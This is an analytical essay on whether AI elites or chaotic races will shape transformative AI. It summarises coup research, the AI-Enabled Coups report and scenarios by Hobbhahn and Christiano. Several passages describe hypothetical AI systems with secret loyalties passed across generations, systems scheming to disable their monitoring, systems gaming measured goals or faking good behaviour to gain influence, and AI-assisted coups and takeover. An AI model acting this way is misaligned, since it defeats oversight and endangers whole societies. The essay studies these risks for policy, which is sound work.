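# Can a small elite plan the arrival of transformative AI, or will events decide it?

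## The question and the two opposing views

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No system has yet had an effect on that scale, but many people who build or study AI think one could arrive within a decade or two. Some expect it to be followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. (The US government has recently begun to use "super intelligence" much more loosely, for AI in general.) People disagree about who, if anyone, will decide how transformative AI arrives.

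Some people fear that a few company heads, officials or rulers will plan the arrival of transformative AI. An AI-enabled elite is a small group that controls advanced AI and can use it to plan and act. The worry about such a group is power concentration, in which a few people can decide for many without needing their consent. The most dramatic route to power concentration is an AI-enabled coup, in which advanced AI makes it possible for a small group to seize power illegitimately. Forethought, a research organisation, has published a report on how such a coup might happen.

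Others think the same company heads and officials have no coherent plan, and expect accident, rivalry and haste to settle the matter. Rivalry creates race dynamics, the pressure on each competitor to move faster than it would choose to if the others held back. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, has written a scenario in which this leads to catastrophe with nobody in charge. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, leans the same way in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on his blog Windows on Theory. He reviews how the arrival of advanced AI could end badly, including through power concentration, and guesses that if it does, the cause will be a "hot mess" of many smaller failures that add up, with no single event to blame. He admits that this sort of scenario is by its nature hard to predict.

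The usual word for this second view is chaos, which has two senses. In ordinary use, and in Hobbhahn's scenario, it means disorder that nobody controls. In mathematics, it means the rapid growth of tiny errors, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system such as the weather. A government in a panic is chaotic in the ordinary sense, but whether AI could ever help rulers foresee the results of their actions depends partly on whether it is also chaotic in the mathematical sense.

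Both camps worry about lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse once reached. Examples might include a dictatorship with machines that follow its orders, or a bad settlement that nobody chose.

### Holding power and having a plan

The two views often answer different questions, even though they sound like opposites. One question is who holds power over AI, and the other is whether those people have a plan for it. A company may own the world's largest data centres without knowing what it wants society to look like after transformative AI arrives, while a think tank with an excellent plan may have no data centres at all.

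Here, a coherent plan has a stated end, steps that lead to it, and provision for what happens if a step fails. The end need only be stated to the people who will carry out the plan, since a group planning in secret would not publish it. "We will build it safely and everyone will benefit" is a hope until somebody says what they will do if the safety tests fail.

Crossing the two questions gives four cases.

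| | With a plan | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Few hold power** | Napoleon's coup of 1799 | The governments that went to war in 1914 |
| **Many hold power** | The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Climate change |

Napoleon and a few fellow conspirators set out to overthrow the French government and did so in two days. A small circle of ministers, monarchs and generals in each capital also took Europe into World War I, and their armies had detailed timetables for mobilisation. But those timetables covered the movement of their own troops, not the war that followed, and, as Barak says, none of the parties intended a global conflict that lasted four years.

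The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a plan that many governments agreed to, with a goal (no new nuclear powers) and steps towards it, such as inspections. It also entrenched the states that had already tested a bomb, so agreement among many governments does not necessarily spread power. In the remaining case, climate change, billions of people burn fuel without intending to warm the planet. Governments have found it easier to agree on targets than on who will do what to meet them.

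The boundaries of the grid are blurry, and people will disagree about how few counts as "few", but it shows the limits of some common arguments. Evidence that a few people hold most of the power over AI does not show that they are directing its development. Nor does evidence that AI leaders improvise, contradict themselves and break their promises show that this power is widely spread. Someone who fears a planning elite has to establish that it has both the power and a plan, but those who expect chaos can fully accept that it has the power and deny only that anyone has a plan or that the plan will work.

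### Older versions of the dispute

Sociologists and political scientists were arguing about this long before AI. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills claimed that the big decisions in the United States had come to be made by the people at the top of the large corporations, the executive branch of government and the armed forces. He defined the elite by these positions, which he called the command posts of society, and so by the means at its disposal. His reason distinguishes having power from having a plan. He wrote that people's ends are often only hopes, whereas means are facts that some people control.

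Mills did not claim that the elite had a master plan, and he denied that one had brought it into being. In his account, its members sometimes coordinate, especially in wartime, but not always skilfully. They miscalculate, and the results are often not what they intended. They may not know how powerful they are, since people at the top tend to notice the resistance they meet more than the power they have. Mills thought they were no less an elite for this, because they held the positions where decisions were made, and their failure to decide could matter more than anything they did decide.

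Mills rejected both the idea that all history is conspiracy and the idea that it is all drift. In his account, drift happens when countless minor decisions add up to a result that nobody intended, which people call fate. Periods are less fated when fewer people make the decisions and have greater means, because more of what happens then depends on small, identifiable groups. His examples include the dropping of the atomic bombs on Japan, the decision on Korea, and an argument among a few men that defeated Admiral Radford's proposal to bomb the troops around Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam. Mills thought that such people are freest to remake their own roles during epochal transitions in social structures, and transformative AI would be roughly that kind of transition.

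Robert Dahl, a political scientist, was not persuaded. He took the opposing view, known as pluralism, that many groups have some power, different groups win on different issues, and no single circle gets its way on everything. In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, Dahl (1958) allowed that the belief that "they" run things has a powerful appeal because it is simple and dramatic and lets the believer feel like an insider. But he objected that people can put it in a form that is almost impossible to disprove. If someone shows that a town's visible leaders do not rule it, the believer can reply that hidden leaders do. If the hidden leaders turn out not to rule it either, the believer can claim that another set stands behind them.

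The pluralists wanted evidence from actual decisions. Dahl found it astounding that neither Mills nor Floyd Hunter, a sociologist who had also argued for elite rule, had seriously tried to examine "an array of specific cases". Domhoff, a sociologist who defends Mills, quotes that charge in *Who Rules America?* in order to reject it. He thinks Dahl replaced the real issue with an argument about method.

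Each side has a point. Dahl's objection about an endless series of hidden rulers does not fit Mills very well, since a general or a chief executive holds office in plain view. But Mills at one point minimally defines the elite as those who decide whatever is decided of major consequence, and by that definition an elite exists wherever anyone decides anything important. His cases are also mostly ones in which a small circle prevailed. A proper test would also need cases in which a small circle wanted something badly and did not get it, and several of the histories that bear on AI are such cases.

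Even if an elite exists and has a plan, its actions may lead to results that nobody foresaw. The sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why this happens so often in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936). The causes include ignorance and error, such as the habit of assuming that what worked last time will work again. People may also want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider its other effects, or feel that their values oblige them to act whatever the consequences.

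One of Merton's causes of unintended consequences is that publicising a prediction can stop it from coming true. Marx predicted that wealth would concentrate and workers would sink into misery. Socialists spread this prediction, workers organised, and their unions slowed what he had predicted. A published plan for AI has the same weakness, because the people it concerns can read it and change what they do.

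Charles Lindblom, a political scientist, thought officials rarely plan in the textbook sense. His essay *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) contrasts two methods, which are compared in *Muddling Through*, a University of Utah teaching page. Under the "root" method, officials first clarify their values and only then analyse policies that might serve them. Under the "branch" method, they do both at once by comparing a few policies that differ slightly from the current one. They adjust, see what happens, and adjust again. People who disagree about goals can still agree on the next step, which may be why so much government runs this way.

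Lindblom also meant this as advice. According to Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation*, he held that muddling through is a good thing, in part because officials can analyse a few practical options far more quickly than every possible one. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, separates Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning from his case for small steps, and judges that the criticism has held up well. That counts against the idea that a small group could plan the whole arrival of transformative AI in advance. But muddling through depends on having later chances to fix mistakes, and if AI brings lock-in, there may be none. Comprehensive planning could then be both necessary and beyond anyone's ability.

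David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the same difficulty in terms of timing. In a 1980 passage reproduced in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he observed that society can control a technology in its early stages but cannot yet know enough about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is apparent, control has become slow and costly. The short version in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Even people who pay attention lack this early knowledge. The law-review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that many of its effects do not exist until people have deployed it widely and arranged their lives and businesses around it.

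Most people who cite Collingridge mention only his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out that he also suggested ways of living with it. He suggested keeping several technical options open, so that none becomes indispensable, and choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when somebody has made a mistake. He also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that rely on specialised and expensive infrastructure. The most advanced AI does badly by that last standard, since developers train it in a small number of enormous data centres.

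He also thought that people could learn some of what they need to avoid big mistakes from earlier decisions of a similar kind, even when nobody yet understands the new technology. If that is right, we can learn something about AI from industrialisation, the atomic bomb and the first computer networks, provided we ask the same questions about each.

### Four questions for every case

1. Was there a stated plan with an end?
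2. Did its holders have the means to carry it out?
3. Did the outcome match the plan?
4. Would a small change of events have altered the outcome?

The plan has to be on record before the outcome, because people in power revise the story afterwards. Mills wrote a mocking speech advising leaders to talk as though they had decided everything if things turn out well, and to say they never had a real choice if things turn out badly. Memoirs are therefore poor evidence for or against planning.

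Asking about means keeps us from mistaking an impressive document for power. The third question is roughly Merton's. Answering it takes some care about whose plan it was, because allies often want different things from the same event.

The last question is about contingency, the dependence of an outcome on events that could easily have gone otherwise. It is the hardest of the four because it requires a judgement about things that never happened, and historians often disagree about such judgements. But the question is needed to tell a good plan from a lucky one. A would-be planner can learn very little from a plan that succeeded only because one man kept his nerve for ten minutes.

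Asking all four questions complicates Napoleon's coup, the clearest case in the grid. There was a plan, much of it the work of Emmanuel Sieyès, a politician who wanted a new constitution and needed a general to help him get it. The conspirators had the means to carry it out, with troops behind them and Napoleon's brother Lucien presiding over the lower chamber. The old government fell, as they had intended, but Napoleon took the power that Sieyès had expected to share on better terms, so the outcome matched Napoleon's ambitions far better than Sieyès's. On the second day the deputies shouted Napoleon down, and the coup might have collapsed if Lucien had not talked the soldiers into clearing the hall. A small elite with a plan did seize a state, and chance helped decide both whether it succeeded and who gained.

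### What the answer changes

Someone who expects a small group to carry out a plan will want wide access to strong models and openness about how companies and governments use them. Someone who expects an accident during a race will more likely want limits on who may use the most capable models, secrecy about how developers build them, and fewer models that anybody can download. They may also want pause pledges, in which a company promises to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches set danger levels without adequate safeguards.

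These remedies conflict, and much of Barak's essay is about this conflict between control and distribution. A pause on new models might entrench the leading companies, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the existing nuclear powers. If the pause still allowed sales, it might make the commercial race worse, with each firm trying to win customers before development resumed. Checking that everyone had stopped could require inspections so intrusive that they would concentrate power themselves.

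His sketch of a "hot mess" shows how one danger can turn into the other. People lose jobs and blame AI, and construction of data centres slows. Computing power runs short, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, and the US government panics and bars new models from general release. After that, only the laboratories and the national-security agencies have the best AI. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a brief lead and is tempted to strike first. Nobody in this story sets out to concentrate power over AI in a few hands, but the government does so in the name of safety when it panics.

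The sketch is an illustration, with no probabilities attached to its steps. Barak also has a stake in the argument, since he works for a company that sells access to AI models and concludes that companies should keep releasing them widely. But one of the dangers he lists is wealth and political power flowing to people who made fortunes in AI, so it would be unfair to read the essay as advocacy for his employer. The remedies would also conflict regardless of who described them.

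Some measures help in either case. Better methods for making AI systems trustworthy would reduce accidents and let courts, legislatures and journalists use AI to watch those in power. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder for anyone to build a biological weapon. But the disputed choices, such as who gets the strongest models and whether a government may order everyone to stop, depend on which danger is greater. Emergency powers over AI make sense against a reckless race, but they could also be exactly what a small group needs to carry out its plan.

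## How a small group could take power with AI

Taking over a country requires the cooperation of many people outside the plot. Soldiers have to follow orders or at least stay in barracks, officials have to keep working, and the public has to tolerate the takeover. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, April 2025) argues that advanced AI could make most of these people unnecessary, so that a few people, or even one, could seize power in an established democracy. The report breaks the general fear of a planning elite into steps that others can examine.

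### Why a coup needs so many people

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 open and illegal attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to unseat their country's leader. Just under half of them (227) succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least seven days. The 1991 coup by Soviet hardliners, who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days, therefore counts as a failure.

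Those odds apply only to plotters who got as far as an open move. Powell and Thyne left out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent a plot to justify a crackdown. Their count therefore omits any conspiracy that collapsed because one member talked to the police. It also omits 52 self-coups, in which a leader already in office throws off the legal limits on that office. A president who used AI to rule without the legislature would be attempting something like a self-coup, so we can't estimate his chances from the 50% figure.

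Coups still happen. In *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025), DW counted two coups and one foiled attempt in Africa within eight weeks, and Powell and Thyne have since added an August 2026 attempt in Niger to their data. But coups are rare in mature democracies, and only 12 of the 457 attempts in Powell and Thyne's original data took place in Europe.

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined why some coups succeed, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and his own list of 471 attempts. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to do. Officers don't want to fire on their own countrymen or end up on the losing side, so they back whichever side they think most other officers will back, even if they prefer the other one.

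An army can therefore go on obeying a government that most of its officers dislike, because each officer expects the rest to enforce the government's orders. Coup plotters have to change that expectation. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. The usual method is to seize the radio station and announce that the coup has already succeeded. Tom Davidson, the first author of the AI report, describes another of Singh's examples in a later podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters gather the senior commanders, tell them everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait for objections. If nobody objects, each commander has some reason to think the others support the coup.

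This helps explain why tiny forces sometimes win and strong ones sometimes lose. Davidson and colleagues mention the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the 10 soldiers who carried out Ghana's 1981 coup. The Soviet plotters of 1991 had far more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side persuaded everyone, including the plotters, that the army was deserting the coup. The plotters then called off their attack on the parliament.

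The historian Danny Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, finds the theory useful but thinks Singh took it too far. Singh concluded that ideology and civilians hardly matter, but seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. In Japan in February 1936, rebels occupied central Tokyo, and some undecided officers considered joining them. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down, and almost nobody was willing to defy a man they considered divine. In Turkey in 2016, the rebels captured a major television station, as the theory recommends, but President Erdoğan spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks. Both coups failed partly because someone outside the plot could still reach the people whose cooperation the plotters needed.

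Plotters still need cooperation after they take office. Davidson told AXRP about a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with how it ran the country.

### What AI would change

Davidson and colleagues are concerned with AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking, and that can control both robots and computers. They did not think such AI existed when they wrote, but they thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years and that there could be an enormous amount of it.

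They estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system, if AI by then needs no more computation than a brain does. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computation differ by a factor of 10,000. They count each copy as five human workers because it can work around the clock, which gives a range of 5 million to 50 billion workers. About 20 million people worldwide work full-time in research and development, so the company's AI workforce would be a quarter of that size at the low end and 2,500 times that size at the high end. They find the upper end more plausible, and much of their case for an overwhelming advantage depends on it.

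Their first worry is AI systems that are "singularly loyal", which follow the instructions of one person or a small group above everything else. Even dictators today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse an order, carry it out slowly or tell a journalist about it. A leader with enough AI could replace them, and replacing soldiers would matter most. Davidson said on AXRP that US military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too, so a president would get little help from them in a coup. A robot soldier would have whatever priorities its makers trained into it.

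A country could end up with such robots without anyone plotting a coup. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival buys robots to replace its soldiers and hurries to deploy them. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, wants the robots to obey him, which sounds reasonable. The makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which comes first. If he later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

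A secret loyalty is harder to guard against. The system appears to serve the ministry or army that bought it but secretly works for someone else, like a spy. Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company would be most likely to benefit, because AI systems may soon do most of the work of building new AI systems. If one generation had a hidden loyalty, it could pass this on to the next, and the loyalty might eventually reach systems that the company sells to the armed forces. An army could test these products thoroughly and still miss the problem, because it began several generations earlier.

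AI systems with hidden loyalties were still a long way off in 2025. Researchers had trained AI systems to hide their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to discover, and it took so much skilled work that someone at a big company would probably have noticed. Detection will improve as well, so hiding a loyalty may not always be easier than finding one. The report's main concern is that outside inspectors will have weaker AI than the company they are inspecting, and that the company will not show them enough.

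The remaining worry is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink, because training costs are rising and governments may merge projects for security reasons. They also expect access to narrow within each project. A company's researchers now need its best models to do their jobs. If AI takes over the research, they could lose both their work and their access, leaving only a few executives and officials with access. A chief executive could cite productivity to demand unrestricted use, and a head of state could cite national security.

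One of their scenarios shows how exclusive access could help an otherwise ordinary military coup. Most of a country's officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters gain control of it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and has all but succeeded. The system serves the same purpose as the captured radio station in Singh's account, except that each officer gets the message from a source he is used to trusting.

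### Fifty conspirators or five

The more people a plot requires, the less likely they are to all stay loyal. Suppose, for illustration, that each conspirator has a 5% chance of defecting, whatever the others do, and that a single defection ruins the plot. The chance that all n conspirators stay loyal is then 0.95ⁿ.

| Number of conspirators (illustrative) | Chance that all stay loyal |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8% |
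| 20 | 36% |
| 5 | 77% |

For a plot of fifty to be as safe as a plot of five, each of the fifty could have only about a 0.5% chance of defecting. People that reliable are hard to find, and trying to recruit them is risky because anyone who declines knows about the plot.

The calculation exaggerates the difference because it assumes that people decide independently. If Singh is right, conspirators watch each other and tend to waver together. In the extreme case, there is a 5% chance that everyone panics and a 95% chance that nobody does, so a plot of fifty is as safe as a plot of five. Real conspiracies are somewhere in between. The assumption of independence probably fits best in the early, secret stage, when members can't easily see what the others are doing. Plots that never get past that stage are also missing from the coup statistics.

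AI systems could also "defect" by refusing to help or alerting somebody. But copies of one model tend to respond to the same request in the same way, so fifty copies are more like one conspirator than fifty. If there is a 5% chance that the model refuses, the plotters have a 95% chance of getting its help, whether they use fifty copies or fifty thousand.

Relying on AI can also work against the plotters. If a developer trains the model to refuse to help them, the whole AI workforce will refuse, without anyone having to persuade individual soldiers. But a plotter can reword a refused request and try again. This is much harder with a general, who will remember the first attempt.

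### If elites no longer need workers

A small group might also gain power without a coup if everyone else lost their economic importance. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome, of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as AI that performs as well as any human across a wide range of cognitive tasks.

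In one mechanism he describes, a few companies in the United States and China could come to supply much of the world's mental labour if the best AI remains expensive and its workings remain secret. Governments desperate for growth and afraid of falling behind would exempt these companies from ordinary rules. The companies would buy up large parts of the economy, including energy and logistics, and then become partners of the security services. They could then punish a firm, or a whole country, by cutting off the AI it depends on.

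AI could also make elites less dependent on everyone else. Throughout history, people with capital have needed workers, and states have needed healthy, educated populations to produce things and fight wars. If machines can do both, elites have less reason to pay for public education and little reason to support a universal basic income for people who lose their jobs to AI. Carvalho also suspects that people would stop learning skills if they couldn't compete with AI at them. That would make them less productive and replacing them even more attractive.

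Davidson and colleagues make a related argument from the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil revenue to be less accountable than those that live on taxes from their citizens. They estimate that about half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. If much of that money went to AI companies instead, a government could live on taxes from those companies and would depend less on its citizens' prosperity. They also mention, but don't pursue, the possibility that an AI monopolist could grow faster than the rest of its country until it owned nearly everything, perhaps without breaking the law.

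These arguments are looser than the argument about coups, and they aren't entirely consistent. According to the coup report, AI will bring in trillions of dollars, whereas Carvalho thinks there may be no boom, and that GDP could shrink if machines replace people. His account of history also partly answers his own fear. He says the advanced economies built their welfare states to stave off socialist revolution. Elites would still have that motive after they stopped needing workers, unless they also had machines that could put down a revolt. So the economic argument partly depends on the military one.

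### How much planning this needs

Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible scenarios start with someone who wants a much more modest amount of power, rather than with a secret master plan. An executive might want AI systems that do what he says, or a president might want the civil service to carry out her programme faster. These are ordinary goals, but either person could end up with the means to take over without having intended it.

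The plan for a coup could come later, and from the AI itself, because the report predicts that advanced AI will be able to plan strategically. The report suggests that a leader might think of a coup only after an AI adviser had pointed out that seizing power was the best way to achieve his goals and had worked out how to do it. In its longest scenario, a fictional Dr Nathan Reeves runs a US government project to build superintelligence. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his work into a weapon, and his AI adviser proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He ends up ordering robots to surround the White House.

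If AI becomes good at political strategy, people who have power but no plan could quickly get one from it. It is therefore not very reassuring that today's AI leaders seem to have no coherent plan. The report assumes that AI will have this skill and does not try to show it. A plan from AI might still fail for the reasons that plans usually fail, especially if the leader's opponents had clever advisers too.

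Opportunism also makes the theory harder to test, because a plot that nobody has thought of yet is even harder to look for than the hidden leaders Dahl complained about. Outsiders can still check whether the conditions for a plot exist. They can ask whom a military AI system is trained to obey, how many people can use a company's best model without supervision, and whether an army buys all its AI from one supplier.

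Several of the report's routes to a coup also depend on haste. For example, armies deploy robots too early because they fear a rival, or a government suspends its usual checks during a pandemic or a war. People who expect chaos could agree, but they would add that the same haste might give the opportunity to someone who had not prepared for it, or cause a disaster before anyone could take advantage.

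### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write rules against coups into their model specs, the documents that set out how their AI should behave. These rules would require an AI system to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around a company's security. They want similar limits in contracts between AI companies and governments. They also say that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies should buy from several suppliers. Using several suppliers may not be enough, because they might all be using the same company's AI to design their products.

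Rules need enforcement, so the report recommends that independent teams try to break the safeguards, that developers log and review how people use AI inside the company, and that security hold up even against the chief executive. It also calls for audits that look for hidden objectives. The report cites a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues in which teams searched for an objective that trainers had hidden in an AI system. Teams that could see the training data found it, but a team that could only question the system did not. Inspectors will therefore need much more access than an ordinary customer gets.

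The last group of measures would stop a few people from having the best AI to themselves. Companies would tell employees, auditors and legislators from all the major parties what their systems can do. They would widely share AI that is good at strategy, since it is mostly useful and most dangerous when only one side has it. AI that is good at hacking would go first to the people who defend important computer systems. Military AI would stay restricted, but several government bodies would oversee it. Davidson and colleagues also advise against merging AI development into one national project, unless this is necessary to reduce another risk.

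The report acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of these measures, but argues that doing so takes time and attracts attention, and that changing some, such as contract terms, requires another party's agreement. The measures should work better against opportunists, who would take power if it were easy but may never try if it is difficult.

It is hardest to specify what a military AI system should do in a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts each claim to have the law on their side. Having it stay out of the dispute, which might seem safest, could allow a coup to succeed. Davidson pointed out on AXRP that if 10% of an army's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing, the 10% would be enough. Coups have always relied on most of the army standing aside. To prevent this, the other 90% would have to judge for themselves which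 orders were legal and resist the illegal ones, and many people would be reluctant to trust a machine with that decision.

### How seriously to take it

The report explains how the main obstacle to coups in democracies, the need for human help, could disappear. It calls the risk "alarmingly high" but does not give a probability. It also makes no claim about how many powerful people would want to seize a country if they could, and without some idea of that, nobody can say how likely a coup is. In the later interview with AXRP, Davidson said democracies had held up well against military coups but less well against elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power, as in Venezuela and Hungary. He expected AI to make this second kind of takeover a fair bit more plausible.

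Critics can object that no single group will have a decisive lead because, as Hobbhahn's scenario assumes, the leading developers are close together. The report itself contains evidence for this. It cites a dataset in which only four groups trained the most expensive AI models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have since. It also mentions DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that came close to the best with relatively little computing power.

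A small lead could suddenly become a large one. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI research is fully automated. If that happened, a company four months behind would face a gap roughly like the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Competition between companies also offers less protection against a small group taking power than it seems to. It does not stop a chief executive from shutting out his own staff, and a head of state might be able to give orders to all the companies at once. Carvalho notes that his argument about giant companies assumes rivals cannot catch up cheaply, but his arguments about elites and declining human skills do not.

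Others doubt that AI will obey its owners. Davidson and colleagues answer that this would not necessarily prevent a coup. Few people would risk using an obviously disobedient AI system, but if a system only pretended to be loyal, someone might use it to seize power and then lose that power to the system. Doubts about obedience might deter a careful plotter, who has to know in advance which systems will support him, but they would do less to deter a reckless one.

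The most awkward objection is that fear of a coup can motivate someone to attempt one. Reeves at first tries to keep superintelligence away from people he distrusts, and the report lists the belief that catastrophe will otherwise follow as one reason someone might seize power. OpenAI's founders tried to build AGI partly because they feared that somebody would create an AGI dictatorship. Anyone who takes the report seriously could conclude that the safest course is to take power before someone else does.

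Davidson and colleagues recommend dividing control among companies, legislatures, courts and perhaps allied countries. They accept that a single national project might slow the race and make it harder for foreign spies to steal AI models, so they allow an exception when centralisation is needed to reduce other risks. The exception is sensible, but people who want central control will claim to qualify for it. Davidson and colleagues also hope that leaders will agree to limits now, while nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. But a company or government that expects to come first has less reason to agree, and even if it does, its rivals may not believe it.

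## How catastrophe could come with nobody in charge

A coup requires someone who wants to seize power, but *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn, describes how AI could lead to disaster even if most of the people involved want to avoid one. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, but he wrote the scenario in a personal capacity. It falls roughly in the middle of the range of ways he thinks AI could go badly wrong. It is not what he expects overall, and he thinks AI development could plausibly go very well.

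### What the scenario assumes

Aligning an AI system means getting it to do what people want. In Hobbhahn's scenario, developers can align transformative AI well enough to make it a major strategic advantage, but nobody knows how to align superintelligence reliably. Companies and armies can therefore use the systems for important work, but they have more to fear from the next generation than they would with much better alignment.

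Even the useful systems sometimes pursue goals slightly different from the intended ones. They also scheme, meaning they secretly work against their supervisors, for example by trying to turn off safeguards that slow them down. Some of these failures cost money and a few kill people. Developers compare them to crashes by self-driving cars and argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. Hobbhahn thinks they would be right about the early systems. But the same argument makes it seem reasonable to release each more capable successor, eventually including one whose harm outweighs its benefits.

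The step from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years. People's decisions still matter at that pace, but people make them under constant pressure. At least three developers are within six months of each other when this step begins. Researchers move between them and details leak, so rivals adopt any improvement within a few months.

Neither companies nor governments have a plan for this step. The companies have no good evidence that their safeguards will work on much more capable systems, and their security is poor. The United States has passed no major law on the safety of the most advanced models, and its government has no last-resort plan for the president to break the deadlock. The armed forces and intelligence agencies help protect the companies' secrets but have not taken over the companies, and neither side is sure who is responsible for what.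 Most of the public dislikes AI, but politicians hear more about jobs than about catastrophe.

In Hobbhahn's timetable, AI replaces a top researcher in 2027, and billions of superhuman AI systems are at work throughout society by 2030. One reader replied that general-purpose AI would not do high-quality novel research in 2026. That now looks wrong, since Barak, on Windows on Theory, describes an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old mathematical conjecture. Hobbhahn's assumption that companies in this position would be extremely unlikely to pause voluntarily has held up less well. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work after incidents in 2026, though neither left the AI race.

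### Five dangers at once

Under these conditions, Hobbhahn expects five dangers to become serious at about the same time:

- Countries go to war because one has gained a strategic advantage in AI, or because another fears that it will.
- A government or a malicious organisation uses AI to cause mass harm, for instance by designing a pandemic.
- A company becomes too powerful for any government to control and decides to take over.
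- A country gains a decisive advantage over all the others and does the same.
- AI systems that nobody controls take over for themselves.

They grow together because they share a source, AI so capable that people who use it are perhaps ten times as productive as those who don't. That makes it worth fighting over, worth stealing and very damaging to give up.

Suppose a company's new model tries to disable its monitoring during tests, and engineers need four months to find out why. Two rivals are less than six months behind. The company's last three models did similar things and have been very profitable, so the chief executive adds another layer of monitoring and releases the new one. An official who wants to stop her has to ask her engineers how dangerous it is, and his superiors are more worried about China. The army already relies on the previous model and wants the upgrade. At a public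 inquiry, each of them could defend the decision and truthfully say that somebody else's behaviour had left little choice. Hobbhahn expects this kind of blame-shifting, some of it accurate and some self-serving.

He gives no probabilities, but several moderate dangers can add up to a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five independently has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe during the transition. The chance of escaping all five is then 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 41%.

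The dangers are unlikely to be independent, since a tense world makes all of them more likely. The table compares independence with two kinds of correlation, keeping the overall probability of each danger at 10%. In the middle row, the transition is equally likely to be tense or calm, and each danger has an 18% chance in a tense world and a 2% chance in a calm one.

| Illustrative assumption | At least one catastrophe | Two or more |
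|---|---|---|
| The five dangers are independent | 41% | 8% |
| They share a tense or calm world | 36% | 11% |
| All five happen or none does | 10% | 10% |

This kind of correlation lowers the chance that anything goes wrong, because the disasters tend to happen together. Dangers can also exclude each other. For example, once a company has taken over the world, no country can. If all five dangers excluded each other, the chance of a catastrophe would be 50%.

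But Hobbhahn mainly claims that the race makes every danger more likely, which is different from saying that the dangers are correlated. If haste raised each of them from 10% to 20%, the chance of at least one would be 67% if they were independent, and still 20% if they always occurred together. One danger can also set off another, as when a cyberattack starts a war. So correlation is reassuring only to someone who already has good reason to think each danger is small.

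### Losing control without a crisis

Before Hobbhahn came to this view, his default scenario was close to one by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano tells two connected stories in which no person plots to take power.

In the story Paul Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but helps less with goals they can't. A police force can improve its crime figures by preventing crime, or by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures. A system that improves the figures by trial and error may find that the second method works better. Investors could own more and more on paper while their advisers manipulate them into thinking that their money is changing the world. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated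 for them to repair without more AI, which has also learned to satisfy measures of its own. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong. Some states may sharply restrict AI, but they quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

In Christiano's second story, training might produce some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. These systems would behave well as long as this was the best way to gain influence, so tests of good behaviour would not weed them out. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to fail, and those failures spread until people can no longer recover. Christiano also imagines a quieter version, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that it has no effect. His second story therefore fits within Hobbhahn's, and the crisis is when hidden failures become fatal.

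Christiano explained in a 2021 interview with AXRP why people could not simply reverse a decision to delegate their work to AI. Once they had handed it over to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI system that did not want the decision reversed. This lock-in would arise from many separate decisions to delegate, each of which might have been sensible.

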